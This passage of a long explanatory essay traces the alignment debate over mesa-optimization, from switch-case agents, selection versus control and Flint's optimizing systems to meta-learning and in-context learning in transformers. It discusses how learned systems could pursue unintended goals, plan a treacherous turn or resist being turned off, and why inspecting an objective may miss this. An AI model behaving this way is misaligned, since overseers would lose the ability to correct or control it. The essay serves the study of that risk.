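Barnett asked how a switch statement could determine an objective. He imagined telling someone to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if tails. He thought it more natural to say that this person is following an instruction with two cases, although one could also say that the person maximizes the probability of being a doctor in worlds where the coin lands heads and a lawyer in worlds where it lands tails.

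Hubinger found piecewise objectives natural enough and saw no reason to expect objectives to be smooth. He also thought piecewise objectives would be easy to interpret, because an inspector would need to understand only the fixed rules in the switch. He expected those rules to be fairly simple, since the optimization would handle most of the difficult parts of the task.

Hubinger worried most about an agent whose objective changes in a feedback loop with its own optimization. Such an agent might plan, change its objective as a result, and then plan again with the new one. An inspector might have to untangle many layers of this. Hubinger thought that humans seem to work this way, so AI systems might too, but he maintained that even these systems would get their robust abilities from search. This brought him close to Shah's view that goals and abilities might be hard to separate, though they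 still disagreed about search.

Barnett replied that anything can count as a maximizer if its objective is allowed enough special cases. A calculator would then maximize the probability of producing its own outputs, and a brick would maximize doing exactly what it does. He argued that at some point the supposed objective plays no part in how the system works.

How far this applies depends on the number of cases. "Goes to red ground" is a short description of the lander, and it correctly predicts what happens when the crater is red, even though the lander doesn't search. So an objective can usefully describe a system that isn't an optimizer, which is roughly Shah's middle level. But if an agent's behaviour depended on ten yes-or-no conditions and differed for every combination, its objective would need 1,024 clauses, and reading them would be about as much work as reading the program. Hubinger's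 confidence is reasonable for a small, fixed switch. Barnett was thinking of nested conditions inside more complicated loops, and he expected tools that look for a single well-defined objective to fail on them.

### When the subroutines search

Barnett allowed his agent's subroutines to perform powerful searches. He argued that agents built around search would therefore have no advantage, since a switch-case agent could run a search whenever one was useful.

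A commenter objected that finding the fastest route to Paris already involves search. The commenter argued that an outer loop might matter little, using the example of an agent that cries when it is in pain, approaches an attractive mate when it sees one, and otherwise searches for the action likely to give it the most grandchildren. Deleting the first two rules, the commenter suggested, would hardly change what anyone should say about the agent. Barnett replied that the failure he meant was in the outer loop, which uses search only as a tool. The commenter, who had thought Barnett meant agents with no search at all, accepted this and withdrew the objection.

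That misunderstanding was easy to make because the post's title refers to malign generalization "without internal search". An agent whose subroutines search supports a narrower claim, that a system can go wrong even if none of its searches has the wrong objective.

For example, suppose someone gives the lander a subroutine that plans the most efficient flight to any set of coordinates. The outer loop finds red ground and passes its coordinates to the subroutine. Over the red crater, the lander would then fly efficiently to the wrong place. As with the fourth maze program, inspecting the search's objective would reveal no fault, because the fault is in the rule that chooses the coordinates.

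This is a serious problem for the plan of making AI safe by finding a network's search and reading its objective, but it is much weaker evidence that a system can be dangerous without search. The simple lander doesn't search but isn't very capable, and the agent that could be highly capable may get much of its ability from search. Barnett gave no example of a highly capable system that doesn't search, and Hubinger gave no evidence that such a system is impossible.

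The commenter who withdrew the objection had also asked why humans evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics would have worked just as well. The question suggests that search is useful in complex environments, at least for creatures like humans, but it doesn't show how much harm a system could do without search.

*Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, a later post, considers a similar argument that there may be no reason to expect a system to become highly capable of pursuing the wrong goal unless it organizes its strategies around an explicitly represented objective. The post treats this argument as too weak to justify ignoring systems without such an objective. But it also suggests that explicit objectives may be more useful to define, because researchers may be able to build a successful theory around them.

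In issue 83 of the Alignment Newsletter, Shah generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could be "following heuristics" instead of searching. He noted in his summary that the heuristics themselves might involve search, and added that people with different intuitions had not found the post convincing. That assessment seems fair, because the post's switch-case agent illustrated how heuristics might scale, but the post gave readers who didn't already expect this little reason to change their minds.

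### What the training data leave open

The lander's failure doesn't depend on whether it searches. In training, all ground is either a pad, which is both red and flagged, or ordinary ground, which is neither. The data include no red ground without flags and no flagged ground that isn't red. A rule for where to land can treat each of these two cases as a pad or not, so four rules fit the training data perfectly. If pads in training also have a third distinguishing feature, such as a bright light, there are six unseen combinations and 2⁶, or 64, rules that fit. The same ambiguity would arise when a searching lander learned what to search for.

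Barnett took up this ambiguity in a third post on 20 January 2020, *Inner alignment requires making assumptions about human values*. According to the summary in issue 85 of the Alignment Newsletter, he argued that inner alignment depends on human values even if the designers have already put their values into the base objective. A network sees that objective only on its training data, which isn't enough to identify it uniquely, so the network has to generalize. Barnett argued that the correct generalization depends on what humans value.

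Shah agreed that the network needs some extra information to generalize correctly. He thought this might be something like a way to make the system *corrigible*, meaning roughly that it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. He said that whether this counts as depending on human values depends on how one defines "values". A corrigible lander might not know whether to choose the red crater or the blue pad, but its operators could redirect it.

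Designers often write the reward as a program, and Hubinger had asked in December about giving the network a copy of that program during training, instead of letting it learn only from samples of reward. The lander would then have access to the actual rule about flags.

Shah was sceptical, mainly because he doubted that an intelligent agent would have separate parts for planning and reward. Even if it did, he thought the copy would not completely solve the problem. A reward function assigns a value to every possible situation, but the planning part would use only some of those values. Its plans could therefore suit any other reward function that assigned the same values to those situations. For example, if a lander had only ever evaluated red, flagged pads and bare ground, a rule based on flags would give the same values as a rule based on colour.

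## 2019 to 2020: looser definitions of goal-directedness

By January 2020, Barnett, Shah and Mikulik agreed that explicit search was too narrow a description of what worried them, but they hadn't agreed on a replacement. Other researchers proposed several looser definitions of goal-directedness in 2019 and 2020. Most of these include at least some systems that pursue a goal without comparing ways to reach it.

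### Selection and control

The earliest was Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control, which he made in *Selection vs Control* (June 2019) in response to Hubinger and colleagues. Demski thought people were using "optimizer" for two different things.

An algorithm that looks for good settings for a neural network is doing *selection*. It can try any setting and get a score for it. Trying one setting doesn't change how good the others are, and only the final choice matters. In *control*, a system such as a heat-seeking missile gets only one attempt. Each turn the missile makes affects which turns it can make later, and the full result comes only when it is too late to change anything.

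Suppose a simple rocket repeatedly turns through half the angle between its nose and its target. If the target is 10 degrees to the left, the angle falls to 5 degrees, then 2.5, and after ten turns it is below 0.01 degrees. If the target swerves, the same rule corrects for it, so the rocket tracks the target without ever comparing two paths.

A thermostat corrects errors in a similar way. Its target temperature is explicit, but Demski pointed out that a more complicated system could link many sensors to many corrections without representing its target in any one place. He thought plants were like this. A guided missile might model where its target is and calculate its course from a formula. It would then have an objective and reason about how to achieve it, but it would have no goal by the 2019 definition because it doesn't search.

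A chess program is also a controller, since it plays one game at a time and every move affects the result. But it chooses each move by selection, and Demski thought the best known way to build a very powerful controller was to put a search inside it. A controller built this way meets the 2019 definition, but Demski thought systems start to resemble agents before they reach that stage.

The distinction affects how to measure optimization in bits. For a selection process, one can compare the chosen option with a random draw from the available options. A missile has no list of options, so someone has to decide what it might have done instead, such as flying straight or tumbling at random, and the number of bits depends on that decision.

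A controller can do harm without searching because its corrections work just as well when it has the wrong target. A rocket that has locked on to a warm chimney will correct for the wind and hit the chimney. Demski thought a powerful learned controller might be severely misaligned in this way. He did not expect it to plan a *treacherous turn*, in which a system behaves well only until it can safely stop, because planning one requires explicit reasoning about the future. He added that nobody understood learned optimizers well enough to be confident about this.

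He couldn't find a sharp line between selection and control. He considered drawing it at perfect feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and a chess program selects moves without knowing their exact value. He preferred to ask whether only the end result matters, but this seemed to class evolution as control, and he regarded evolution as obviously a selection process. He ended by suggesting that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

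### Why the 2019 paper chose search

A co-author of *Risks from Learned Optimization* endorsed the distinction and explained in a comment why the paper had focused on selection. A system that selects should still choose an output that scores well by its own objective when given a very different input, whereas a controller seemed more likely to stop working. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument and thought a controller might behave coherently across a very broad range of situations. The co-author wanted a definition based purely on behaviour, because behaviour causes the harm, but the paper's team hadn't managed to find one.

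A definition based on control would also make it hard in practice to call any trained agent a non-optimizer, because reinforcement learning puts every network in the role of a controller.

A later post, *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map*, gives a reason to doubt that controllers are the more fragile of the two. In its example, one can search a pile of rocks by weight either by entering every rock's mass in a spreadsheet and searching that, or by comparing the rocks directly on a balance. The spreadsheet method can fail if the scale drifts, the measurements are imprecise, the file gets corrupted or someone picks up the wrong rock at the end. The direct comparison needs only a working balance. Similarly, many feedback controllers work well even when their designers' model of the system is slightly wrong.

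Demski accepted, also with low confidence, that a learned controller was more likely than a searcher to behave incoherently in new situations. He noted that the argument from compression doesn't apply to controllers, but some controllers could be simple for another reason. If a formula gives the best action, a rocket-like controller needs only a model of the world, an objective and the formula. It would also use little computation, so limiting computation enough to prevent learned search might not prevent this kind of controller.

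A commenter in the thread doubted that formulas would be enough for harder tasks. A rocket might have to identify a good target in an area and choose a path that evades countermeasures, and the commenter thought it would be surprising if the best policy for this involved no search. Shah and Hubinger had disagreed about the same question in chess, and the discussion in this thread didn't resolve it either.

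In August 2020, Demski applied the distinction to trained networks and divided mesa-optimizers into *mesa-searchers*, which search internally, and *mesa-controllers*, which might steer towards a goal using only simple heuristics. Mesa-controllers sounded less worrying to him at first because they don't plan strategically with a model of the world, but reports of networks that seemed to keep learning after training made him less sure. One commenter thought he was underestimating "deep thermostats", since most reinforcement learning algorithms already look like a thermostat on top of a model.

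In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski went further and claimed that the most useful definition of a mesa-optimizer doesn't require explicit search. He argued that if systems that meet only a weaker definition cause similar problems, researchers need stronger methods to prevent them. This is a good reason to test safety methods against controllers, but the category is very broad because control, as Demski describes it, depends on how effective a system is at what it does, regardless of what happens inside.

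### Treating a system as if it had goals

Barnett's proposal to define mesa-optimizers by the intentional stance has the same feature. Dennett describes three ways to predict what something will do: applying physics to its parts, assuming it will work as designed, or treating it as having beliefs and desires and asking what it would then be rational for it to do. The third is the intentional stance. It is the practical choice against a chess program, because a player who leaves her queen undefended can predict that the program will take it even if she knows nothing about its code.

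Dennett held that ascribing a goal to something is worthwhile only if it predicts more than a simpler description would. This was his answer to the objection that one can find a goal to fit anything, even a brick. His test makes goal-directedness a matter of degree, but also makes it depend on the observer. Someone who has only watched Barnett's lunar lander fly may have no better way to predict where it will land than to say that it wants red ground, while an engineer who can read the three rules that steer it would use the same statement only as a convenient abbreviation. One commenter on mesa-optimizers embraced this consequence and suggested that researchers ask when a simple model of an AI system as a planner becomes predictably useful, rather than when the system crosses a sharp threshold.

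The stance has a more serious problem with trained networks. During training, an observer would predict the same flights whether they assumed the lander wanted to reach the pad or wanted to reach red ground. They may not learn which description is better until after the lander has come down in the crater.

### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint tried to describe optimization without mentioning minds or goals. In *The ground of optimization* (June 2020), he gives a three-part definition of an *optimizing system*, based on how the system's physical state changes over time.

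- **A basin of attraction, B.** This is the set of states from which the system can start.
- **A target set, T.** This is a much smaller set of states, and the system tends to end up in one of them from anywhere in B.
- **Robustness.** The system still tends towards T if something disturbs it on the way.

A commenter pointed out that the last part adds nothing to the other two. If a disturbance leaves the system inside B, the system will reach T anyway, and if the system is pushed out of B, the definition doesn't require it to reach T. Flint acknowledged that his idea is very close to that of an attractor, a standard concept in the mathematics of systems that change over time.

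One of his examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly replaces it with

x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

The correction raises x if it is too small and lowers it if it is too large. From 1, the next guess is 1.004. If someone changes the stored guess to 3 while the program is running, the next guess is 2.916, and later guesses still converge to about 1.41421. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this.

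*The ground of optimization* allows any number as the first guess, but only some guesses lead to 1.41421. Positive guesses up to about 15 do, while −1 leads to the negative root and 100 leads to larger and larger numbers. This fits Flint's general point that every basin has an edge, beyond which the system no longer moves towards its target.

The definition applies to the whole system, here the computer and the stored guess together. Flint therefore rejects the question of whether a person's liver is an optimizer. The person and the economy form an optimizing system for making money, and the liver is necessary for it, but he doesn't think one can generally isolate a part that does the optimizing. His clearest example is a tree, which grows towards full size from many starting states and recovers from losing branches, but doesn't divide into a part that optimizes and a part that is optimized.

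Flint also asks how easily a tiny physical change could give a system a different target, which he calls *retargetability*. If someone replaces the 2 in the formula with a 3, the program finds the square root of three. Similarly, changing a few memory cells in a robot that moves a vase can make it put the vase somewhere else. But making a tree grow leaves of a different shape would require changing the DNA in all its cells. Retargetability is close to what earlier sections called a separable objective, and a system can have it without searching.

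Several commenters found cases that the definition handles badly. One described a program that finds the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function by solving an equation. The program seems to be an optimizer, but it computes the answer directly instead of improving on an initial guess. Another thought the definition was too broad because it includes bacteria, which optimize for infection, and runaway warming, which tends towards higher temperatures. This commenter argued that AI is different because it learns, meaning that it can steer towards a goal without knowing in advance what kind of world it is in, and that solutions to pandemics and global warming are unlikely to help with that.

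### Shah's version of the argument for risk

Shah thought Flint's definition was better than earlier attempts and used it to restate the case for worrying about AI. In his version, a task consists of an environment and a target set of states, such as a workshop and the states in which it contains a finished chair. An AI system solves the task if adding it to the environment produces an optimizing system for that target set. The more tasks it can solve, and the more varied they are, the more general it is.

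As developers apply more general systems to useful work, those systems will also resist more kinds of disturbance, possibly including attempts to turn them off. People might then face a system that robustly moves the world towards a target they didn't want. This argument doesn't require a search or a stored objective, which Shah considered an advantage. He also said he didn't like the 2019 definition. By mesa-optimization he usually meant that running a network's parameters produces a computation that does "reasoning".

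Shah saw two difficulties. First, an accounting program and its human user together form an optimizing system for correct accounts, so the program alone might wrongly count as an optimizing AI. Shah suggested requiring the result to survive changes in the human's behaviour. Second, the definition leaves out motivation, and he had no solution to this. The definition describes where things end up, not what anything is trying to do, so it can't express *intent alignment*, meaning that a system is trying to do what its operators want. Flint agreed that motivation was very hard to capture from the outside.

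### Behaviour or a list of traits

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that goal-directedness is a property of a system's behaviour, not its internal structure. On this view, two systems that would act identically in every possible situation are equally goal-directed, even if one is a chess program that searches and the other is a lookup table of its moves. Under Shimi's definition, people can still study a system's structure to predict its behaviour, as long as they don't treat the structure as the goal-directedness itself.

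A later comment on *Selection vs Control* tried to connect the two approaches by suggesting that every system that searches internally is also an optimizing system in Flint's sense, although many optimizing systems don't search. Someone objected that a planner with a badly wrong map may search hard without moving anything in the world towards its target. The first commenter replied that the program's memory still moves reliably towards a state that contains a solution. That preserves the connection, but it means a system can count as optimizing without moving anything outside its memory towards its target.

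Richard Ngo took a different approach in *AGI safety from first principles* (September 2020). He proposed six traits that make a system more of a goal-directed agent:

- self-awareness, or understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning, or considering a wide range of possible courses of action, including long ones;
- consequentialism, or judging plans by the value of their outcomes;
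- scale, or sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
- coherence, or being internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best;
- flexibility, or adapting its plans as circumstances change.

Ngo regards each trait as a spectrum and doesn't claim that the list is complete. A system can therefore plan very well within a game without understanding its own place in the world. This is more informative than a yes-or-no answer, but the traits have no weights, so the list can't be used to rank a short-sighted planner against a far-sighted system that plans poorly. Two of the six traits also still involve search, because considering many plans and judging them by their outcomes is a graded form of what the 2019 definition requires. A pure controller scores low on both, however effective it is.

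### Four cases

Applying these accounts to four systems shows where they differ. Most of the verdicts below are inferred from the accounts, because their proponents did not always discuss these systems. Shimi's view has no row because it covers what a verdict may depend on but includes no test.

| | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Red-seeking lander | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 definition | No | No | No | Yes |
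| Selection or control | Neither in any useful sense | Control | Control | Control, with selection inside |
| Intentional stance | Adds nothing | Adds a little | Useful if the rules are unknown | Very useful |
| Flint's definition | No | Yes, with its heater and a room | Yes, with red ground in view | Yes, against opponents it reliably beats |
| Ngo's traits | None | Almost none | Some flexibility, but no planning | Planning and consequentialism, within the game |

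Flint discusses the bottle cap himself. Water inside the bottle tends to stay there, but the target set is no smaller than the set of starting states. If someone moves a water molecule outside, it also has no tendency to return.

When optimization is defined by whole systems, whether the chess program belongs to a system that optimizes for winning depends on its opponent. Against a weak player, the program and the game move towards a win from many positions, even if someone removes one of the program's pawns, but against a much stronger player they don't. Under the 2019 definition, the program's classification doesn't depend on the opponent, because the program runs the same search in both matches.

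The thermostat and the lander get similar verdicts in every row, even though only the lander pursues something its designers didn't want. None of these accounts measures danger, which also depends on what the system can affect and whether its target is right.

### What the looser definitions give up

Under the 2019 definition, someone inspecting a network for its goal can look for the score that guides its search. If they know only that the network is a controller, or part of an optimizing system, they don't know where in it to look.

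Testers could instead check the network's behaviour, but only in a sample of situations, which may not include the red crater. Each yes-or-no feature that can vary doubles the number of possible situations. With 20 features, there are about a million, and testing one per second would take 12 days. With 50, it would take more than 35 million years.

*Defining optimization*, an undated page from a research group that lists the topic as one of its core problems, acknowledges a similar gap. A formal definition can determine which systems are optimizing without giving anyone a way to tell whether a particular system is one of them. The group therefore also wants practical methods, which might rely on approximations or assumptions about the system.

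Flint's retargetability, meaning how easily a system's target can be changed, recovers some of what the looser definitions leave out. Barnett's lander doesn't search, but if one component detects red ground and all three rules use its output, an engineer could make that component detect blue instead, and the lander would fly to the real pad. If training had spread the preference for red across thousands of parameters, the lander would fly the same way, but the engineer would have to change all those parameters to retarget it, which would make it more like the tree.

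## August 2020 onward: whether networks that learn while running count as optimizers

Researchers had mostly tested the looser definitions on imagined systems such as the red-seeking lander. In August 2020, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, drew attention to real networks that kept improving at new tasks after their training ended. The post described this as a second learning algorithm that had emerged without anyone designing it, and took it as evidence for mesa-optimization. Shah and Hubinger accepted the experimental results but didn't think they were evidence for mesa-optimization.

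### Learning with fixed parameters

The experiments came from *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* by Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), a group mostly at DeepMind that included the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. Many of the experiments used *bandit problems*, named after slot machines. A player repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability.

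Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a recurrent network to choose between two levers. The network carried some of its activations over from one choice to the next, and at each choice it received its previous choice and the resulting reward as input. The reward probabilities changed from one problem to the next, so always preferring the same lever would have earned little reward. After training, the researchers fixed the network's parameters and gave it new problems. It tried both levers and came to favour the better one. Since its parameters could no longer change, any information it had gained about the levers had to be in its activations.

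A very simple rule can also produce this kind of improvement. Suppose a player stays with a lever after a win and switches after a loss. If one lever pays 90 percent of the time and the other 10 percent, the player switches after 10 percent of turns on the good lever and 90 percent of turns on the bad one. In the long run, the player spends 90 percent of the time on the good lever and wins 82 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random choices. The player has to remember only the last choice and its result.

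The network did something more sophisticated when the payouts changed over time. A common way to track a changing payout is to update an estimate after each reward:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward − old estimate)

Here α is the learning rate. If the old estimate is 0.5 and the player wins a reward of 1, the new estimate is 0.55 when α is 0.1 and 0.75 when α is 0.5. Older rewards also lose influence faster at the higher rate. A reward from five choices ago has 59 percent of the influence of the latest one when α is 0.1, but only 3 percent when α is 0.5. The rate should therefore be higher when payouts change often than when they are stable.

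Wang and colleagues found that the network's choices responded more strongly to recent rewards when the payouts were less stable, as if it had raised its learning rate α. This rate is separate from the learning rate of gradient descent, which determines how far training moves the parameters and no longer applied once they were fixed.

Another experiment tested for something closer to planning. The player chooses A or B, which leads to one of two rooms, and the room may pay a reward. Suppose A leads to room 1 and B to room 2 80 percent of the time, and the reverse otherwise. If A unexpectedly leads to room 2 and the room pays, a player who repeats rewarded choices will pick A again. A player who considers the layout will pick B, because B usually leads to room 2. The network chose more like the second player.

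The post's author thought this sounded like search. But if the layout stays the same throughout training, the network could instead learn to repeat its choice after an expected transition with a reward or an unexpected one without a reward, and to switch otherwise. The network can follow this rule in all four cases without looking ahead, so its choices alone can't show that it planned.

### The argument from the brain

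In Botvinick's account, this kind of learning emerges when a system with memory is trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. Wang and colleagues proposed that the brain meets these conditions. In their theory, the chemical dopamine carries a signal that slowly trains the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, and activity in that region then carries out a second, faster kind of learning.

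The post argued that if the networks differ from the prefrontal cortex mainly in scale, larger networks might do something much like mesa-optimization. Humans are the only example of a highly competent general learner, so evidence that human brains work this way would make it more likely that capable AI systems will too. The post acknowledged that this argument depends on giving some credence to Wang and colleagues' theory and to the idea that search happens in the prefrontal cortex.

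The author also cited a similar network from OpenAI that could escape mazes, and found it hard to see how the network could do this quickly and reliably without searching. This argument is weaker because the junction rule in the earlier maze example gets out of many mazes without comparing routes. The author joked about being a "search panpsychist", someone who sees search everywhere, and worried that the usual idea of search was too narrow.

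In a related discussion, someone suggested two reasons why training might produce a second reinforcement learning algorithm. The outer algorithm might adapt too slowly, or its rewards might be so rare that a network would learn faster by giving itself rewards more often. A network that rewarded itself might contain something like a stored objective. For example, it might reward itself for each new corridor it explores and keep exploring after it has seen the exit. The bandit experiments put little pressure on the network to develop its own rewards, since it received the real reward as an input after every choice.

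### Why Shah and Hubinger were unmoved

Shah called the result "extremely basic RL theory". When a player can't see everything that matters, the best policy depends on what has happened so far. In a bandit problem, the best policy must therefore keep track of past rewards, and Shah thought it unsurprising that reinforcement learning finds a nearly optimal policy. He compared this to a deep Q-network that looks at the ball in Pong to decide where to move, which people describe as responding to observations. He argued that the same dependence on observations looks like the emergence of a learning algorithm in bandit problems because researchers have long studied those problems and proposed "learning algorithms" for them.

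He didn't dispute that description, and agreed that the learning took place in the network's activations, but he objected to people changing their minds over a result they should have expected. He also thought the experiments were about zero evidence that a network's parameters encode a search algorithm, since they showed only that the network behaved well.

Hubinger agreed. He had already told Adam Shimi that nothing in the post was new and that it wasn't evidence about the internal structure of networks. This confused the post's author, because Hubinger and colleagues had described the same experiments in 2019 as the closest existing machine learning research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. The two statements are compatible, since the experiments may have come closest because they trained networks on tasks where learning while running is useful, even though they didn't show what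 the networks did internally. Hubinger had also known about the experiments for at least a year, so they gave him no reason to change his estimate in 2020.

Shah's argument is convincing for the bandit experiments, but it is still necessary to check that training finds the policy that theory predicts. Hubinger and colleagues had warned that gradient descent might fail to find a search algorithm even where one would help. The experiments showed that training could at least find an adaptive policy, though this matters less for the dispute about search.

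### Two meanings of mesa-optimization

Shah thought the deeper problem was that people used "mesa-optimization" for two different things.

- **Learning in activations.** A trained network gets better at a task while it runs, without any change to its parameters.
- **Explicit search.** A trained network searches by a stored objective, as the 2019 definition requires.

He couldn't imagine how an intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning could fail to do the first, since an intelligent system can presumably learn quickly. If "mesa-optimizer" means a system that does the first, the chance that deep reinforcement learning produces one is just the chance that it produces AGI, and an experiment with bandits should hardly change anyone's estimate of that. Whether a network does the second depends on its internal algorithm, which the bandit experiments didn't examine.

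Shah explained that when he read *Risks from Learned Optimization*, he had unconsciously taken search as an example that stood in for learning more broadly and was easier to reason about. When he discussed the paper with others, he found that they disagreed about what "search" meant and how much mesa-optimization depended on it.

This resolves most of the apparent contradiction in his own statements.

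| Date | Shah's statement | Meaning that fits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Mesa-optimizers are quite likely if anyone builds AGI | Learning in activations |
| August 2019 | About 70 percent, if AGI comes within two decades from current techniques | Learning in activations |
| December 2019 | Most powerful AI systems are very unlikely to be optimizers as the 2019 paper defined them | Explicit search |
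| June 2020 | AGI from deep learning implies mesa-optimization | Learning in activations |

His reasoning in June 2020 was much the same as in issue 58 of the Alignment Newsletter a year before. He added that a network trained separately for each task would have to relearn how the world works every time.

Someone asked Shah about a giant network that learns to predict real-world data and a separate interface that consults it to carry out tasks. The questioner thought the two together might amount to an AGI, but neither part seemed to be a mesa-optimizer. Shah replied that he meant the whole system, which fit his usual, looser meaning of the term. He also allowed that people might give such a system new goals by instructing it. A system could therefore fit his meaning without having a fixed objective of its own.

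If any AGI from deep learning must learn while it runs, the 70 percent estimate that Shah gave AI Impacts should have been close to 100 percent. He may have become more confident during the following year, or he may have meant something slightly narrower in 2019. There was still confusion about two years after the June 2020 comment, when someone was surprised to read that Shah didn't expect mesa-optimizers in practice and asked whether he had changed his mind.

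The two meanings raise different worries. A network that only learns while it runs may have no stored objective for an inspector to find. But one commenter pointed out that it could still gain abilities its developers didn't expect, which matters if they consider the network safe because it failed to do something dangerous in tests.

Demski, who had cited the post when he separated mesa-controllers from mesa-searchers, accepted that the experiments were only weak evidence. He thought there was a spectrum from "just learning the task" to "learning to learn", with Pong near one end. Training tightly constrains a network that only recognizes which familiar task it faces, but a network that learns new tasks as it runs could more easily pursue the wrong goal competently. Demski saw no reason for networks to stop moving along this spectrum, so he now thought inner alignment problems were probable.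 Shah found this reasonable.

### One step of gradient descent in a transformer

The same question soon arose about transformers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its parameters, an ability called *in-context learning*. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) argued that small transformers can learn this way by running gradient descent on the examples, and described such networks as mesa-optimizers.

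Their main example was linear regression. The input contains pairs of numbers, xᵢ and yᵢ, followed by a new number, x_q, whose partner the network has to predict. A linear model predicts w × x, where w is a number to be learned. Its loss over N examples is

L(w) = (1/2N) × Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

Gradient descent subtracts the slope of this loss, multiplied by a step size η, from w. If w starts at zero, one step gives

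w = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ·xᵢ

Multiplying by x_q gives the prediction:

prediction = (η/N) × Σ yᵢ·(xᵢ·x_q)

Suppose the examples are (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6), so the correct w is 2. The products of x and y add up to 28. With η = 0.1, one step moves w from 0 to about 0.93 and reduces the loss from 9.33 to 2.65. The prediction for x_q = 4 is then 3.73, while the right answer is 8. A second step moves w to 1.43 and the prediction to 5.72.

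An attention layer can compute the same prediction without storing w. Attention compares a query with a key for each piece of the input, then adds up the pieces' values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Von Oswald and colleagues used a simplified version, *linear attention*, in which the weight is the raw product of query and key. With x_q as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each yᵢ as a value, the weights are 4, 8 and 12. Multiplying them by the values 2, 4 and 6 gives 8, 32 and 72, which add up to 112. Multiplying that by η/N gives 3.73 again.

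The construction shows only that a transformer could carry out a step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small attention-only transformers on regression problems and found that they either closely resembled models trained by gradient descent or had parameters that matched the construction. Deeper networks outperformed plain gradient descent because they also learned to correct for a loss that is steeper in some directions than in others.

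In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues extended this to sequences in which each item was a fixed but unknown linear function of the one before it, plus noise. They reported that early layers paired each item with its predecessor, which gave the later layers a set of examples to fit. The trained networks could also use the same method on ordinary regression problems.

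### Whether the objective is separable

The regression network learns in its activations, but whether it has an explicit objective is much less clear. It never calculates the squared error or compares one value of w with another. Its prediction formula comes from someone choosing squared error as the loss and working out the slope beforehand.

An engineer couldn't make the network minimize absolute error instead by replacing its loss function, because the network doesn't contain one. With absolute error, the first step uses only the sign of each y, so the sum becomes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 and w moves to 0.2 instead of 0.93. A linear attention layer can't reduce each y to its sign, so the engineer would have to add a different calculation.

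One critic distinguished programs that can compute the slope of any function from programs that compute a single function that happens to be the slope of another. The transformers are the second kind. The critic thought calling them optimizers was empty if they couldn't adapt to a different objective, since a brick would also qualify by that standard.

Someone who had described the result as mesa-optimization found this persuasive but asked where to draw the line. A network might switch between three loss functions depending on its input, or an engineer might be able to switch between them by changing one parameter. Neither case seems very different from a program with a replaceable objective, and the person suspected there was no clear cutoff.

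People can easily change the line that the network fits by changing the examples in its input, without touching its parameters. If the answers are 3, 6 and 9 instead of 2, 4 and 6, the network fits a steeper line. But they can't easily change how it measures a good fit. Being able to change only the line doesn't seem enough to show that the network has a separable objective in the sense that mattered to the doubters, who wanted to know what a network would try to bring about.

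Another commenter thought the type of objective mattered more than its location. In this view, most optimization problems, including fitting a line, are safe, and the danger comes from objectives that concern consequences in the world. Someone replied that a definition limited to systems that seek power through consequences would also exclude gradient descent, which everyone in the discussion regarded as an optimizer. Both points seem right. The regression networks are good evidence that training can produce optimization in the broad sense, but they provide very little evidence about whether it produces planners.

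### From regression to language

In *Do pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) objected that earlier studies had trained networks specifically for in-context learning, on millions of regression problems, whereas large language models learn from ordinary text. They also argued that these studies had relied on constructed parameters unlike those of real language models.

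Shen and colleagues also compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. The two methods changed the model's outputs differently and were not equally sensitive to the order of the examples. Order makes no difference in the regression formula, because 8 + 32 + 72 is the same in any order. They concluded that the equivalence was still an open hypothesis. Their results count against a close match with ordinary gradient descent, but a model could still run some other learning algorithm on its internal representations.

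Some in-context learning may involve little learning. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in examples with random ones, which barely reduced the performance of several language models on classification and multiple-choice tasks. A model that was fitting the examples should have done much worse. The models apparently used the examples mostly to identify the task, which would place them towards the safer end of Demski's spectrum.

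*Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, by Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), found that large models could follow reversed labels in a prompt's examples, such as "negative" for favourable film reviews, while small models largely ignored the reversal. This fits Demski's expectation that networks would rely more on what they learn while running, although it doesn't show what algorithm they use.

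*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) showed more generally that the effect of context on a transformer block is equivalent to a small change in the parameters of the layer that follows attention. For example, if a layer multiplies an input of 3 by a parameter of 2, the result is 6. If the context raises the input to 4, the result is 8. The layer would get the same result if the input stayed at 3 and the parameter rose to about 2.67.

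This makes it natural to say that the network learns from its context, but the equivalent change also depends on the query. If the context raises a 5 to 6, the equivalent parameter is 2.4, not 2.67, so the context doesn't generally produce one updated model that the network then applies to every query. The equivalence is also so general that it can't be used to distinguish networks that optimize from those that don't. Shah had made a similar point about responding to observations.

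Researchers have also begun to build the optimization into the network itself. *MesaNet*, by von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), describes a recurrent layer that uses a standard numerical method to solve a regression problem over the preceding text at every step. In language models with about a billion parameters, it outperformed earlier recurrent designs, especially on tasks that required long context, but needed more computation while running.

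Programmers wrote both the optimization and its objective into these models, so nobody has to infer either. But the objective only measures how well a layer's memory fits the text so far. A model could use that memory to plan or to apply heuristics, so an inspector can't determine from the layer's objective what the model as a whole will pursue.

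## 2021 onward: the cost of computation enters the argument

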